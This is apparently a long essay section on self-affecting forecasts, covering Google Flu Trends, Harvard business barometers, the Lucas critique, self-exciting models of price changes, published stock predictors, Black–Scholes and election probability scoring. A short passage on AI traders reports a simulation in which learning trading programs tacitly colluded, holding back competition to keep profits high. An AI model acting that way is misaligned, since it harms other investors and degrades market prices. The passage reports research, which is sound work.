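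Regular checks against the official data would have caught much of this. Each week's error helped predict the next week's, so the engineers could have corrected for it. On weeks outside the data used for fitting, Google's estimates were off by an average of 0.49 percentage points, a simple projection from the CDC's older reports by 0.31, and a combination of the two by 0.23. Searches therefore did carry information about flu, but they improved on the projection only when combined with the slower CDC data they were meant to anticipate.

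Google instead redesigned the model to dampen unusual search spikes caused by media coverage, which it had blamed for the error. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) evaluated the redesign over the 2013–14 season and concluded that the model still appeared flawed. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### Looking for a reaction to the flu estimates

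Google's flu estimates could in principle have pushed up later ones. If newspapers quoted a high estimate, worried readers would search for flu and raise the next one. The errors should then have grown just after the press quoted the estimates, and most where it quoted them most. Google's explanation concerns news about flu in general, and there seems to be no study that separates the effect of covering the estimates from that of covering the disease. People can also distort such a measure on purpose, as campaigns and companies have done with Twitter's trending topics because journalists watch them, but there is no sign that anybody did so with the flu estimates.

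Google's estimates could conceivably also have changed the amount of flu. Copeland and colleagues write that health officials "often make far-reaching decisions based on predicted flu incidence". If an alarming estimate led officials to prevent infections, the CDC's figure would be lower than Google's, as it was. Showing this would require comparing places where officials acted on Google's figures with similar places where they waited for the CDC's, and nobody appears to have done so. This explanation for the overshoot is unlikely, because officials would have had to more than halve the flu in January 2013 with measures that nobody else noticed. It also could not account for the overestimates in summer, when there was little flu to prevent.

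## Economic forecasts and the Lucas critique

Most people who heard the Facebook and flu forecasts had no reason to act on them. Manufacturers and investors, however, buy economic forecasts in order to act on them, and their decisions affect the outcome. Economists therefore encountered the problem of people reacting to forecasts early, and they have argued about its size ever since.

### Barometers for business

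American forecasters of the early twentieth century borrowed openly from meteorology. Roger Babson sold financial statistics to banks and brokers, and after the panic of 1907 he decided that his customers also wanted guidance about the future. In 1911 he published the Babsonchart, which combined data such as construction, immigration, business failures and crops into waves around a level he considered normal. He took from Newton the idea that every expansion must produce an offsetting contraction. Walter Friedman (2026), in the magazine *Financial History*, describes how Babson also sold maps of prosperous and depressed regions that looked like weather reports, and told business leaders to use forecasts as sailors use meteorology.

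Economists at Harvard University offered a more exact tool, a chart with three curves. Their Harvard Economic Service sold a weekly letter for $100 a year. Curve A tracked speculation, using stock prices and New York bank clearings. Curve B tracked business, using commodity prices and payments through banks outside New York. Curve C tracked money, using short-term interest rates. According to Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez (1986), in *Forecasting the Depression*, the service told subscribers that when curve A fell, curve B would begin to fall six to twelve months later. Friedman (2009), in *The Harvard Economic Service and the Problems of Forecasting*, recounts that the service also made agreements with economists abroad, including John Maynard Keynes.

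The curves matched the years 1904 to 1913 very well because the economists had searched a large body of statistics from those years for series that would match. Google's engineers later chose their flu queries in much the same way. Warren Persons, who designed the curves, left out the data for 1914 to 1918. Sambor (2016), in *Celebrated, Criticized, and Copied Around the World*, quotes his explanation that war and government control of industry had disrupted the normal relations between speculation, business and banking. Persons treated the disruption as temporary, but his explanation also implied that the curves worked only while the government behaved roughly as it had before the war.

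The Harvard economist W. L. Crum thought that a business barometer, unlike a weather barometer, might affect what it measured. He later told graduate students that in the summer of 1929 a statistical assistant at the service had seen signs of a sharp downturn in the charts. Crum saw no cause for one and feared that a gloomy forecast from such an influential source could itself hurt markets and the economy, so he kept it out of the published report.

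Fair and colleagues checked the story by fitting modern statistical models to the service's own data. A model with the service's stated delays forecast no collapse as of that summer. A more flexible model, in which each curve could depend on recent values of all three, forecast a fall of almost 15% in industrial production over two years. That forecast came from a drop of more than 10% in the speculation curve between March and June 1929, which other stock indices from the period don't show. The assistant may well have seen something alarming, but it was weak evidence of a depression.

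On 5 September 1929 Roger Babson told a business conference, "Sooner or later a crash is coming, and it may be terrific." Share prices fell at once, in what journalists called the Babson Break, and soon recovered. Given the timing, traders were probably reacting to the forecast. But Babson had given similar warnings since the mid-1920s while prices kept rising, so the episode is poor evidence that his speech caused the crash seven weeks later.

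The Harvard forecasters were mostly optimistic. In December 1929 they predicted a recovery by spring, and in June 1931 they wrote that an improvement was already under way. Two years of confident forecasts from famous economists did not revive the economy, though the slump might have been deeper without them, which nobody can now measure. The optimism was not necessarily a tactic, since Fair's team found that statistical models re-estimated as the slump went on also failed to predict that the decline would continue.

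### Morgenstern's objection

Morgenstern wrote most of his case against economic forecasting at Harvard, while the forecasting service there was at its height, and published it in Austria in 1928. Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, writes that he made several different arguments and contradicted himself. He argued that economic records were too short and too mixed for probability methods, and that the mechanisms behind prices were too irregular for any exact law. Earthquake forecasters face versions of both difficulties. His remaining argument was that consumers, unlike stars, react to forecasts.

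Morgenstern wrote that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty, an example described in *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014). Each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too, and the chain of guesses has no end. Morgenstern thought the problem could only be worse in an economy, which has far more than two people.

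The illustration of Holmes and Moriarty makes the problem look harder than it usually is. Holmes gains by proving Moriarty's prediction wrong, but a manufacturer who reads that a recession is coming is not trying to prove the forecast wrong. He cuts production to protect himself, and if enough others do the same, they bring on the recession, as Crum feared. An accurate public forecast is impossible only if people's reactions would make every number the forecaster could announce wrong. The traffic analyst who broadcast 60 had found a number that was still correct after people reacted to it. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani proved that such a number exists under fairly general conditions.

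Past records don't show how people will respond to a published forecast. In the 1970s the economist Robert Lucas found a similar gap in the records that would remain even if nobody published forecasts.

### Decisions inside the equations

By then economists had replaced barometers with systems of fitted equations. They used them to forecast the next few quarters and also to advise governments on taxes, spending and inflation. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the models were well designed for forecasting but could provide no useful information about the effects of new policies. He wrote the typical model as

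yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y describes the state of the economy, such as output and prices, x covers government policy and other outside influences, and ε stands for random shocks. The economist estimates the numbers in θ from past data. To compare two policies, the economist runs the model with two sequences of x and keeps θ the same.

The equations for consumption, investment and wages summarise what households and firms decided to do, and those decisions depend on what people expect taxes, prices and incomes to be later. If the government changes how it sets its policy variables, x, people will sooner or later change their expectations, and the equations' parameters, θ, will change too. Lucas therefore wrote θ as θ(λ), where λ describes the government's policy rule. A new policy then affects the economy directly, through x, and indirectly, by changing how people respond. Economists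 call a relationship structural if it stays the same when policy changes. A correlation may hold for decades without being structural if policy never changed enough to break it.

In Lucas's simplest example, people spend 90% of what they regard as their lasting income, which they estimate from a weighted average of their past incomes. With plausible weights, an economist who studies them will find that they spend $387 of an extra $1,000 in the year they receive it. If the government then announces a permanent extra $1,000 a year, the economist's fitted equation predicts $387 of additional spending in the first year and $592 in the second. These predictions are too low, because people who understand the announcement will spend $900 more at once. If the government instead announces a single payment of $1,000, the equation again predicts $387 in the first year. This is far too high, because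 people who spread the money over their future, discounting it at about 5% a year, will spend only about $45 of it that year.

Lucas's second example was a tax credit for new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by assuming that firms expected each one to last. Governments trying to end a recession want firms to expect the credit to end, because a temporary credit gives firms a reason to buy now.

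At the rates Lucas used, 14% interest and 15% annual depreciation, owning a $100 machine for a year costs a firm $29. A permanent 10% tax credit reduces that to $26.10. If the credit will disappear next year, the firm pays $90 today and ends the year with a machine worth $85 at the restored full price, so the year costs it only $17.60, a saving almost four times as large. Firms may also put off purchases in ordinary years, hoping the credit will return. Allowing for that, Lucas calculated that a credit that lasts one year and returns after five years on average would stimulate about 4.5 times as much investment as the standard method implied. He thought the true ratio was probably somewhat lower, because he had assumed that firms adjust fully within a year.

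### The Phillips curve

Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve, and many concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas argued in 1976 that the pattern comes from inflation that people did not expect.

Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and that every 2 points of surprise inflation lower it by 1 point:

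u = 5 − (π − πᵉ)/2

If people have expected 2% inflation for many years, an economist who plots the records will find the line u = 6 − π/2, where u is unemployment and π is inflation, both in per cent. The line leaves out expected inflation. The government uses it to predict that 6% inflation will bring unemployment down to 3%, and in the first year it does. Then workers and firms come to expect 6% inflation and set wages and prices accordingly, and unemployment goes back to 5% while inflation stays at 6%. To get unemployment down to 3% again, the government would have to raise inflation to 10%, and later to 14%. If it returned inflation to 2% while people still expected 6%, unemployment would rise to 7%.

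In Lucas's version, sellers see the price of their own goods before they know what is happening to prices in general. When their price goes up, they can't tell whether their goods are more in demand or all prices are rising. They attribute a share of the rise to demand and produce more. The share is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² measures how much prices vary between markets, and σ² how unpredictable the general price level is. If the two are equal, sellers treat half of any unexpected rise as a reason to produce more. If the government makes inflation so erratic that σ² grows ninefold, they treat only a tenth of it that way. A government that keeps trying to surprise people will therefore flatten the very curve it is relying on.

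Lucas wrote that fitted Phillips curves had roughly forecast the start of the inflation then under way, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed.

### Short-term forecasts and new policies

Lucas did not dismiss economic forecasting. He called the short-term record of the large models an unquestioned success, and he explained it by what forecasters actually did. They re-estimated their equations often, ignored data from before 1947, and when an equation had been too high for several quarters they lowered it by the average error. Such habits make sense if θ drifts:

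θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + νₜ₊₁

where ν is a small random change each period. A forecaster who keeps up with the drift will do well for the next quarter. Over a long period the small changes pile up without limit, so good quarterly forecasts are no evidence that a model can show what a policy will do over ten years. Part of the drift, Lucas suspected, was people adapting to changes in policy, and part came from other sources such as new technology.

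Even short-term forecasts can fail when a policy changes abruptly. If the government announces a temporary surcharge on income tax, people who know it will end go on spending much as before, and an equation that predicts spending from after-tax income will be wrong in the first quarter.

Lucas's argument differs from Morgenstern's in what people react to. Morgenstern's consumers react to a forecast they have read, whereas Lucas's workers and firms react to what the government does and is likely to do, even if they have never heard of the model. Keeping the forecast secret would solve Morgenstern's problem but not Lucas's. A silent test would not have exposed Lucas's problem, because forecasts made and scored under the old policy would have looked accurate.

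A forecast can also change people's behaviour through the policy it prompts. In the Phillips curve example, the forecast of 3% unemployment leads the government to raise inflation, which changes people's expectations and makes the forecast wrong. Report 9 may have altered the British epidemic partly in this way, by influencing ministers. Lucas's remedy was for governments to follow rules that people understand. He thought outside observers could predict how people would respond to a policy only if both saw it the same way, and that no conceivable model could predict the response to unannounced, improvised decisions.

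### Tests that found little

Economists accepted the argument quickly but were slow to test it. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas and found almost no evidence for his critique. They also tested the critique directly on the demand for money in Britain. If it mattered there, the fitted equation should have changed when the behaviour of its input variables changed. The equation stayed stable, which they took as a refutation, and they reported that many other studies had reached similar results.

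In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) instead concluded from the same survey that careful tests were hard to find. They treated the critique as a hypothesis to test on particular equations. One set, the kind Lucas's followers preferred, included people's expectations of the future. The other used only past values, so according to the critique it should have been less stable when policy changed. They fitted both sets to American data from 1966 to 1997, which covered the Federal Reserve's abrupt shift in 1979 to fighting inflation much harder. The backward-looking equations fitted far better, and some of the forward-looking ones appeared less stable.

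This is consistent with Lucas, who argued that a model must describe expectations correctly, so an equation that describes them wrongly can break down too. Estrella and Fuhrer also qualified their own results. A model that has survived past policy changes may fail after a larger one, and a test that finds no instability does not prove stability.

They also had trouble detecting the change in policy itself. An equation for the Federal Reserve's interest rate, fitted to data up to 1979, had a typical error of 0.77 percentage points in that period and 1.85 afterwards. Yet only one of their two formal tests found a break in 1979, and only weakly. Such tests have little chance of detecting the policy change's weaker effects on everybody else, which matters for the whole debate.

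Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, worked out how faint those effects should be. He assumed an economy in which people look ahead, so the critique holds by construction, and calculated what an economist would find by fitting an equation with only past values. The table shows the weight this equation gives to last period's output when predicting this period's. Under the mild policy, the central bank raises interest rates by 1.1 points for each point of inflation and by 0.5 for each point of output above normal. Under the strict policy, it raises them by 2.5 and 1.0 points.

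| How much people look ahead | Mild policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A little | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Moderately | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Very strongly | 0.65 | 0.37 |

The change between the two policies is about as large as the one economists estimate for the United States. If people look ahead only a little or moderately, which Rudebusch considered realistic, the equation shifts by less than a tenth, too little to detect in a few decades of noisy data. He confirmed this by simulating data from a more realistic model with the historical changes in policy and testing the simple equations on them. The equations held up very well. In his view, Lucas was right in principle, but economists could still use simple models for policy changes no larger than past ones.

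Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, replied that the usual tests were biased towards stability. Those tests assume that random errors are equally large before and after a change in policy. That assumption failed in the United States, where inflation and output became much steadier after the early 1980s. When Lubik and Surico simulated an economy in which a policy change had altered the equations, the standard tests often missed the break. Once they allowed for errors of different sizes, the tests detected a break in both the simulations and the American data.

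One explanation for the calmer economy after the 1970s involves ordinary people's self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose everybody expects higher inflation. If the central bank raises interest rates by less than the expected rise in inflation, as it seems to have done in the 1970s, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, people spend more, and the extra spending can produce the inflation they expected. If the bank raises rates by more than that, borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms, people spend less, and the expected inflation does not occur. A change in the policy rule can therefore change how the whole economy responds to expectations, as well as the size of a few coefficients.

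The result weakens the earlier evidence against Lucas but does not prove his explanation. A corrected test can show that the equations changed in the early 1980s, but not that policy caused the change, because oil prices, banking rules and technology were changing as well. Economists have only a handful of large policy changes to study, far fewer than the aftershock sequences available to seismologists.

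### Learning from policy surprises

Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, proposed a way to evaluate a new policy rule without modelling everyone's decisions. They start from occasions when a central bank surprised people by departing from its usual rule. Economists who have measured how the economy responded to such surprises can combine the measurements to reproduce the path interest rates would follow under a different rule.

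Suppose that after an oil shock, inflation is 2 points too high and the central bank's existing rule raises interest rates by 1 point. In the past, each point of surprise rate increase has lowered inflation by half a point. A stricter rule would raise the rate by 1.5 times the excess inflation. To estimate its effect, researchers add a surprise increase of about 1.14 points, which brings the total rate rise to 2.14 points and excess inflation down to 1.43, as the stricter rule requires. In a real economy, people also respond to the rates they expect next year and later, so researchers need measured responses to announcements about future rates, one for every date that matters. They have measured only a few, so they look for the combination of surprises that comes closest to the new rule.

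McKay and Wolf proved that the Lucas critique does not prevent economists from using the effects of past interest-rate surprises to predict the effects of a new policy rule, if people care about the rule only because it determines the current and expected path of interest rates. People then have no reason to respond differently to the same path whether it comes from a new rule or from a series of surprises under the old one. The proof also requires responses to be proportional, so that a surprise twice as large has twice the effect. The result is therefore more reliable for modest policy changes than for drastic ones. Many standard models meet the first condition, but Lucas's own model of the Phillips curve does not, because how strongly its sellers respond to a price rise depends on how erratic policy has made prices in general.

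## The aftershock model applied to financial markets

Futures traders react to a price change within seconds, and trading programs within milliseconds, whereas Lucas's workers and firms adjust to a new policy over months or years. Price changes therefore come in bursts, much like earthquakes, and since the mid-2000s researchers have fitted self-exciting models to them.

### Price changes as shocks and aftershocks

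Much of this work uses the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract on the main American share index and one of the most heavily traded contracts in the world. At any moment, buyers offer up to one price and sellers will accept no less than another, higher price. The price of the latest trade jumps back and forth between the two even when neither changes, so researchers usually track the average of the two, called the mid-price, and count every change in it as an event.

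In the model, background events are price changes caused by outside news. Triggered events are price changes caused by earlier ones, for example when a program sells because the price has just dropped. The branching ratio equals the triggered share of all events, so Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, read it as the share of price changes that the market generates itself. If prices moved only in response to news, as the strictest version of the efficient-market hypothesis holds, the ratio would be close to zero.

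That reading overstates how much price moves trigger one another. A fund that wants to sell 10,000 contracts usually splits the order into many small ones, and each may move the price. The model counts most of these moves as triggered by earlier ones, although they all come from one decision, like a burglar's break-ins in one evening.

### Estimates from 0.3 to 1

Filimonov and Sornette fitted the model to 24 million mid-price changes between 1998 and 2010. They used an exponential kernel and a constant background rate, and re-estimated both in windows of 10 to 30 minutes. The branching ratio was about 0.3 until mid-2000, reached 0.6 by 2002 and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They linked the rise to the growth of automated trading. Higher trading volume did not explain it, because the rise disappeared when they kept each day's number of price changes but randomized their times.

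They also proposed the ratio as a warning signal. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a large order set off a chain of automated selling and S&P futures plunged. The ratio climbed from 0.72 to 0.95 at the worst moment, and it was already unusually high 15 minutes earlier. On 27 April, when prices fell about as far after a downgrade of Greek government debt, the ratio hardly moved. Two days are too few to test a warning signal. The early reading on 6 May was in the top 5% of estimates, but with a new estimate every five minutes, about four readings that high would occur on an average day.

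Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, disputed the rise. They fitted a model with a power-law kernel, the slowly fading kind that seismologists use, to data on the same contract from 1998 to 2011, two months at a time. Their estimate of the branching ratio stayed close to 1 for all 14 years. At exactly 1, each price change would trigger one more on average, so a market would need almost no news to keep moving.

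They traced the disagreement to the short windows. With a power-law kernel, the share of an event's direct aftershocks that arrive later than time T is

(τ₀ / T)^ε

where τ₀ is the shortest reaction time and ε, which they estimated at 0.15, sets how slowly the influence fades. If the fastest traders need a second to react, about a third of the aftershocks come more than 30 minutes later, so a 30-minute window misses them. If the fastest traders need a hundredth of a second, only a sixth come that late. The measured ratio rises although the true one has not changed. Hardiman and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data. They set the true ratio to 1 throughout, let reaction times shorten as they had in the real market, and applied the 2012 method. It produced a ratio below 1 that rose steadily, much like the published one.

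### Clustering without any aftershocks

Longer windows bring back the problem from the burglary studies, in which a changing background rate looks like triggering. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, gave a shortcut that makes the problem easy to see. Count the events in many long periods of equal length, and then

n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

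If events arrive independently at a constant rate, the variance of the counts equals their mean and n is 0. Suppose that no price change triggers another, but news makes half of all days busy, with 20,000 price changes, and the other half quiet, with 10,000. The mean is 15,000 and the variance about 25 million, so the formula gives an n of 0.98.

In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) tested the rival method on simulated data. For each trading day, they generated price changes at random times, at a constant rate that matched the real day's total. These data contained no triggering, yet a fit like that of Hardiman's team gave a ratio near 1 for almost the whole period. Hardiman's team had corrected for the usual pattern within a day, in which trading is busiest at the open and the close. But that correction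 doesn't account for differences between days, and the number of price changes could differ by a factor of two to five between days in the same two months. It also doesn't account for surprises such as the Federal Reserve's unexpectedly large rate cut on 18 September 2007, which set off a burst of trading within minutes. Standard checks of the fit did not reveal the error.

Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, let the background rate vary and used a statistical criterion that allowed more variation only if it improved the fit enough. They strongly rejected a ratio of 1 and argued that researchers had mistaken trends and outside shocks for long memory within the market. In a follow-up on the E-mini and the euro–dollar exchange rate, *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*,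 Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021) found that assuming a constant background rate has little effect on the estimated ratio over two hours or less but can raise it by as much as 0.3 over several days.

Omi, Hirata and Aihara (2017), in *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate*, show how much these choices change the estimated branching ratio for a single data set. They fitted 16 versions of the model to 122 trading sessions of a Japanese share-index future in the first half of 2016. The kernel was a sum of one to four exponential curves. With several curves, it can fade quickly at first and slowly later. The table gives the average branching ratio for some versions.

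| Background rate | One exponential | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant all session | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Can change direction every two hours | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Can change direction every 30 minutes | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Flexible curve | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

The best-fitting version used the flexible curve and two exponentials, and it put the self-generated share at 41%. Estimates from the two-hour and flexible backgrounds differed most on days with news. On 28 April 2016, prices dropped sharply after the Bank of Japan disappointed traders by leaving its policy unchanged. The ratio for that session was 0.91 with the two-hour background and 0.48 with the flexible one.

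The background can also be too flexible. If it follows every burst of trading, it will absorb real chain reactions and push the ratio towards zero, as Filimonov and Sornette pointed out. Their own estimates are also unreliable, because they assumed a constant background within each window. The 2026 work on common signals showed that a background that drifts over about ten minutes can look like strong triggering, and a window of 10 to 30 minutes does not remove such a drift. The case against a ratio of exactly 1 is strong, but the true figure could be anywhere in a wide range below it. The estimated distance from 1 would be a poor safety gauge for regulators because it depends mostly on the modeller's assumptions.

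### An earthquake model for crash warnings

The aftershock model can be used to forecast crashes without knowing why they cluster. *Interpreting Financial Market Crashes as Earthquakes* (Gresnigt, Kole and Franses, 2014) fitted the model, known as ETAS, to daily returns on the S&P 500 index from January 1957 to September 2008. It counted the 5% of days with the largest losses as crashes, which gave 687 crashes in 13,738 trading days, and used the size of the loss as the magnitude. In the fitted models, earlier crashes triggered 78–85% of later crashes, and larger crashes triggered more of them.

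Their system raised an alarm whenever the model put the chance of a crash within five days above 50%. In a test covering September 2008 to the end of 2012, it raised an alarm for about 60% of the five-day periods that contained a crash and 18–19% of those that did not. Their skill score, the difference between these two rates, was 0.41–0.43, compared with zero for a model with a constant crash rate.

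Most of that skill comes from the tendency of bad days to follow bad days. For the chance of a crash within five days to reach 50%, the crash rate has to average about 0.14 a day, more than 12 times the fitted background rate. In the simplest version of the model, which gives all crashes equal weight, that takes about five crashes in quick succession. The system cannot warn of a crash that comes out of a calm market, just as an aftershock forecast cannot warn of the first earthquake. During the worst of the crisis, up to the start of 2010, it raised an alarm in about 85% of the periods with a crash, but also in about 40% of those without one.

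Standard volatility models, which finance had used for decades and which predict large moves after large moves, were slightly better than ETAS at forecasting crashes. ETAS was better at forecasting large moves in either direction, and it ran in half a second instead of an hour or more. In *Interpreting Financial Market Crashes as Earthquakes*, a summary for investment professionals, Wildy (2015) found the analogy sensible but wanted tests on more data, and noted that people cause crashes, unlike earthquakes.

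Gresnigt and colleagues intended their alarm to make traders, regulators and risk managers act, but they tested it on past prices, so nobody could react to it. Suppose instead that an index stands at 100 and everybody trusts a warning that it has a 60% chance of dropping to 90 this week and a 40% chance of staying at 100. Its expected value is 94, so nobody will pay 100 today, and the price drops to about 94 as soon as the warning comes out. The warning has immediately caused most of the predicted fall. The index then either loses about another 4% or gains about 6%.

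The warning could also prevent the crash if it led investors with large debts to sell some of their holdings early instead of all at once later, or deepen it if frightened investors sold more than the odds justified. The outcome depends on how investors respond to the warning, which past prices do not show. Traders' reactions are less likely to invalidate a forecast of volatility, because it doesn't tell them whether to buy or sell. That may be why volatility models have kept working for so long even though they are public.

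Self-excitation therefore differs from reaction to a forecast. Earthquakes trigger one another but don't react to forecasts. Drivers who avoid a road after a traffic broadcast are reacting to a forecast, although no car's journey triggers another. Markets can have both, and the two overlap because many traders act on private forecasts and their trades are among the events in the data. A self-exciting model fitted to past prices includes the effects of those forecasts, but not the effect of a new forecast that everybody trusts.

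### Returns after publication

Academic journals have provided a rough experiment on how people react to new forecasts. Since the 1970s they have published many characteristics of companies, such as size or a recent rise in share price, that predicted which shares would do better than others. An investor can buy the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. If other readers do the same, they push up the price of the first group and push down the price of the second, which shrinks the profit and makes the published prediction self-defeating.

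The profit would also shrink if the predictor had been a fluke. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated the two explanations by dividing the history of 97 predictors into three periods: the one the original researchers studied, the time from the end of their data to publication, which averaged 56 months, and the time after publication. If a predictor was a fluke, its profit should vanish as soon as the original data end, but if people are reacting to the article, the profit should shrink mainly after publication.

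The average predictor earned 0.58% a month in the original data. After adjusting for differences between predictors, McLean and Pontiff found that returns were 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. They attribute at most 26 points of the fall to chance findings, because traders who saw drafts early probably caused some of the first decline, and at least the remaining 32 points to people trading on the published research. The split is not very stable, since their 2013 draft, with 82 predictors, put the two declines at 10% and 35%.

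Other evidence fits the idea that traders learned of the predictors from journals. After publication, trading in the affected shares increased, and so did bets against the shares that the predictor ranked lowest. Returns fell less for predictors whose shares were hard or risky to trade, which would have made the strategy less attractive to readers. Each predictor's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors, and less closely with those of predictors not yet published, as if the same investors were now trading on all the published ones. Returns fell most for the predictors with the highest original returns, but this would also happen if those original returns were partly due to chance.

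Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2024), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, searched 29,000 accounting ratios by computer and kept those that had predicted returns with conventional statistical significance. Although the computer picked them out decades later, these predictors kept about half of their power after the original period, about the same as predictors from peer-reviewed journals. Publication therefore can't be the whole explanation for the decline. Professional investors may have found many of the patterns without reading about them, or cheaper trading may have eroded all such profits at once. McLean and Pontiff did find that the decline they measured remained after they adjusted for a general trend over time. The evidence that traders react to published research is good, but 32 points is probably too precise an estimate of how much.

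### Black–Scholes

In options trading, a published formula at first made prices more like its own predictions. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, at a later date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published an equation for its value V:

∂V/∂t + ½σ²S² ∂²V/∂S² + rS ∂V/∂S − rV = 0

Here S is the share price, t is time, r is the interest rate and σ is the share's volatility, which the equation treats as constant. If one measures time backwards from the expiry date, uses the logarithm of the share price and removes the effect of interest, the equation reduces to

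∂u/∂τ = ½σ² ∂²u/∂x²

Physicists use this equation to describe heat spreading along a rod. On its last day, an option to buy a share at $100 is worth nothing if the share price is below $100, and is worth the difference if the price is above. A graph of the option's value against the share price has a sharp corner at $100. The corner is smoother further from expiry, just as uneven temperatures along a rod smooth out over time.

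With the share at $100, three months to expiry, an interest rate of zero and a volatility of 20% a year, the option is worth about $4. At 30% volatility it is worth about $6. Traders can run the calculation backwards to find the volatility that a market price implies. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should imply the same volatility, whatever their strike price.

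The sociologist Donald MacKenzie told the formula's history in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, its prices often differed widely from the formula's. Black sold sheets of calculated prices to traders, who carried them onto the trading floor. The traders sold options priced above the sheet and bought those priced below it, which pushed market prices towards the formula's. By the mid-1980s the two matched closely, partly because traders had used the formula. Cheaper trading and easier borrowing, both of which the formula assumes, also helped.

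On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by about 20%, which is practically impossible under the assumptions of the Black-Scholes formula. Many funds had been following portfolio insurance, a strategy derived from the same theory, which involved selling index futures as prices fell. The theory assumes that such sales are too small to affect the price. MacKenzie argued that they may have deepened the crash, in which case using the theory made the market fit it less well, but it is unclear how much they contributed. Since then, options that pay out in a steep fall have cost more than the formula implies, so options with lower strike prices have higher implied volatilities. Traders still use the formula, but mainly to convert option prices into implied volatilities, which they no longer expect to be the same at every strike price.

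MacKenzie's evidence is a single history, and there is no options market that developed without the formula to compare it with. But early option prices differed from the formula's, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that Black and Scholes only described what traders were already doing.

### Traders that use AI

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, first released in 2023, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked ChatGPT whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. Its answers predicted the next day's returns, but the profits from trading on them declined as more investors adopted language models. We would expect this decline if the predictor were self-defeating, but a few years of data can't rule out chance.

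Trading programs can also learn from one another's behaviour. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), simulated a market in which several informed programs learned to trade by trial and error. Without communicating or being told to cooperate, the programs began to hold back from competing, which kept their profits high and made prices less informative. Testing one program on past prices couldn't have revealed this, because past prices don't respond to its orders.

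## Election forecasts expressed like weather forecasts

Voters don't act on forecasts to make money, as traders do, but an election forecast may still persuade some of them to switch sides or stay at home. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, only weather forecasts rival election forecasts in public exposure, and parties, campaign organisations and investors follow election forecasts too.

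Election forecasters borrowed from meteorology a way of stating and checking forecasts, not a model of how events unfold. News reports on polls traditionally give each candidate's share of the vote. A probabilistic forecast combines many polls and gives the chance that a candidate will win, much as a weather service gives the chance of rain. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get m% of the vote in a two-way race, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s points, then

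chance of winning = Φ((m − 50) / s)

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve to the left of the point z standard deviations above its centre. If the forecaster expects 52%, the candidate has an 84% chance of winning when s is 2 and a 69% chance when s is 4. Forecasters therefore need a good estimate of their own error, which is hard to get from polls. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) point out in *Projecting Confidence* that the real error of polls is often about twice the sampling error that pollsters report, and that many polls can miss in the same direction. They think this is why so many forecasters in 2016 put Hillary Clinton's chances above 90%.

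### Brier's score for rain forecasts

Meteorologists had suggested attaching numbers to their confidence as early as 1906, but they disagreed about how to grade forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, warned that grading could tempt forecasters into "playing the system" by announcing whatever would score best instead of what they expected. Brier proposed a score that would remove the temptation. The Brier score is the average, over many forecasts, of the squared gap between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Brier added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his figures are double those that forecasters use today.

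In Brier's example, ten real forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.1 on today's scale, where lower is better. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill who announced 30% every time would have scored 0.21. Brier also checked calibration on a longer series of 85 forecasts. It rained after 7% of the forecasts that gave rain less than a 20% chance, but after only half of those that gave it 80% or more, so the forecasters were much too confident when they gave rain a high chance.

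A line of algebra shows why the score rewards honesty. If the true chance of rain is p and the forecaster announces f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right depends only on the weather. The second is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by announcing the true chance. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a score of 0.21 for announcing 70%, 0.25 for announcing 50% and 0.30 for announcing 100%.

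### When the forecast affects the result

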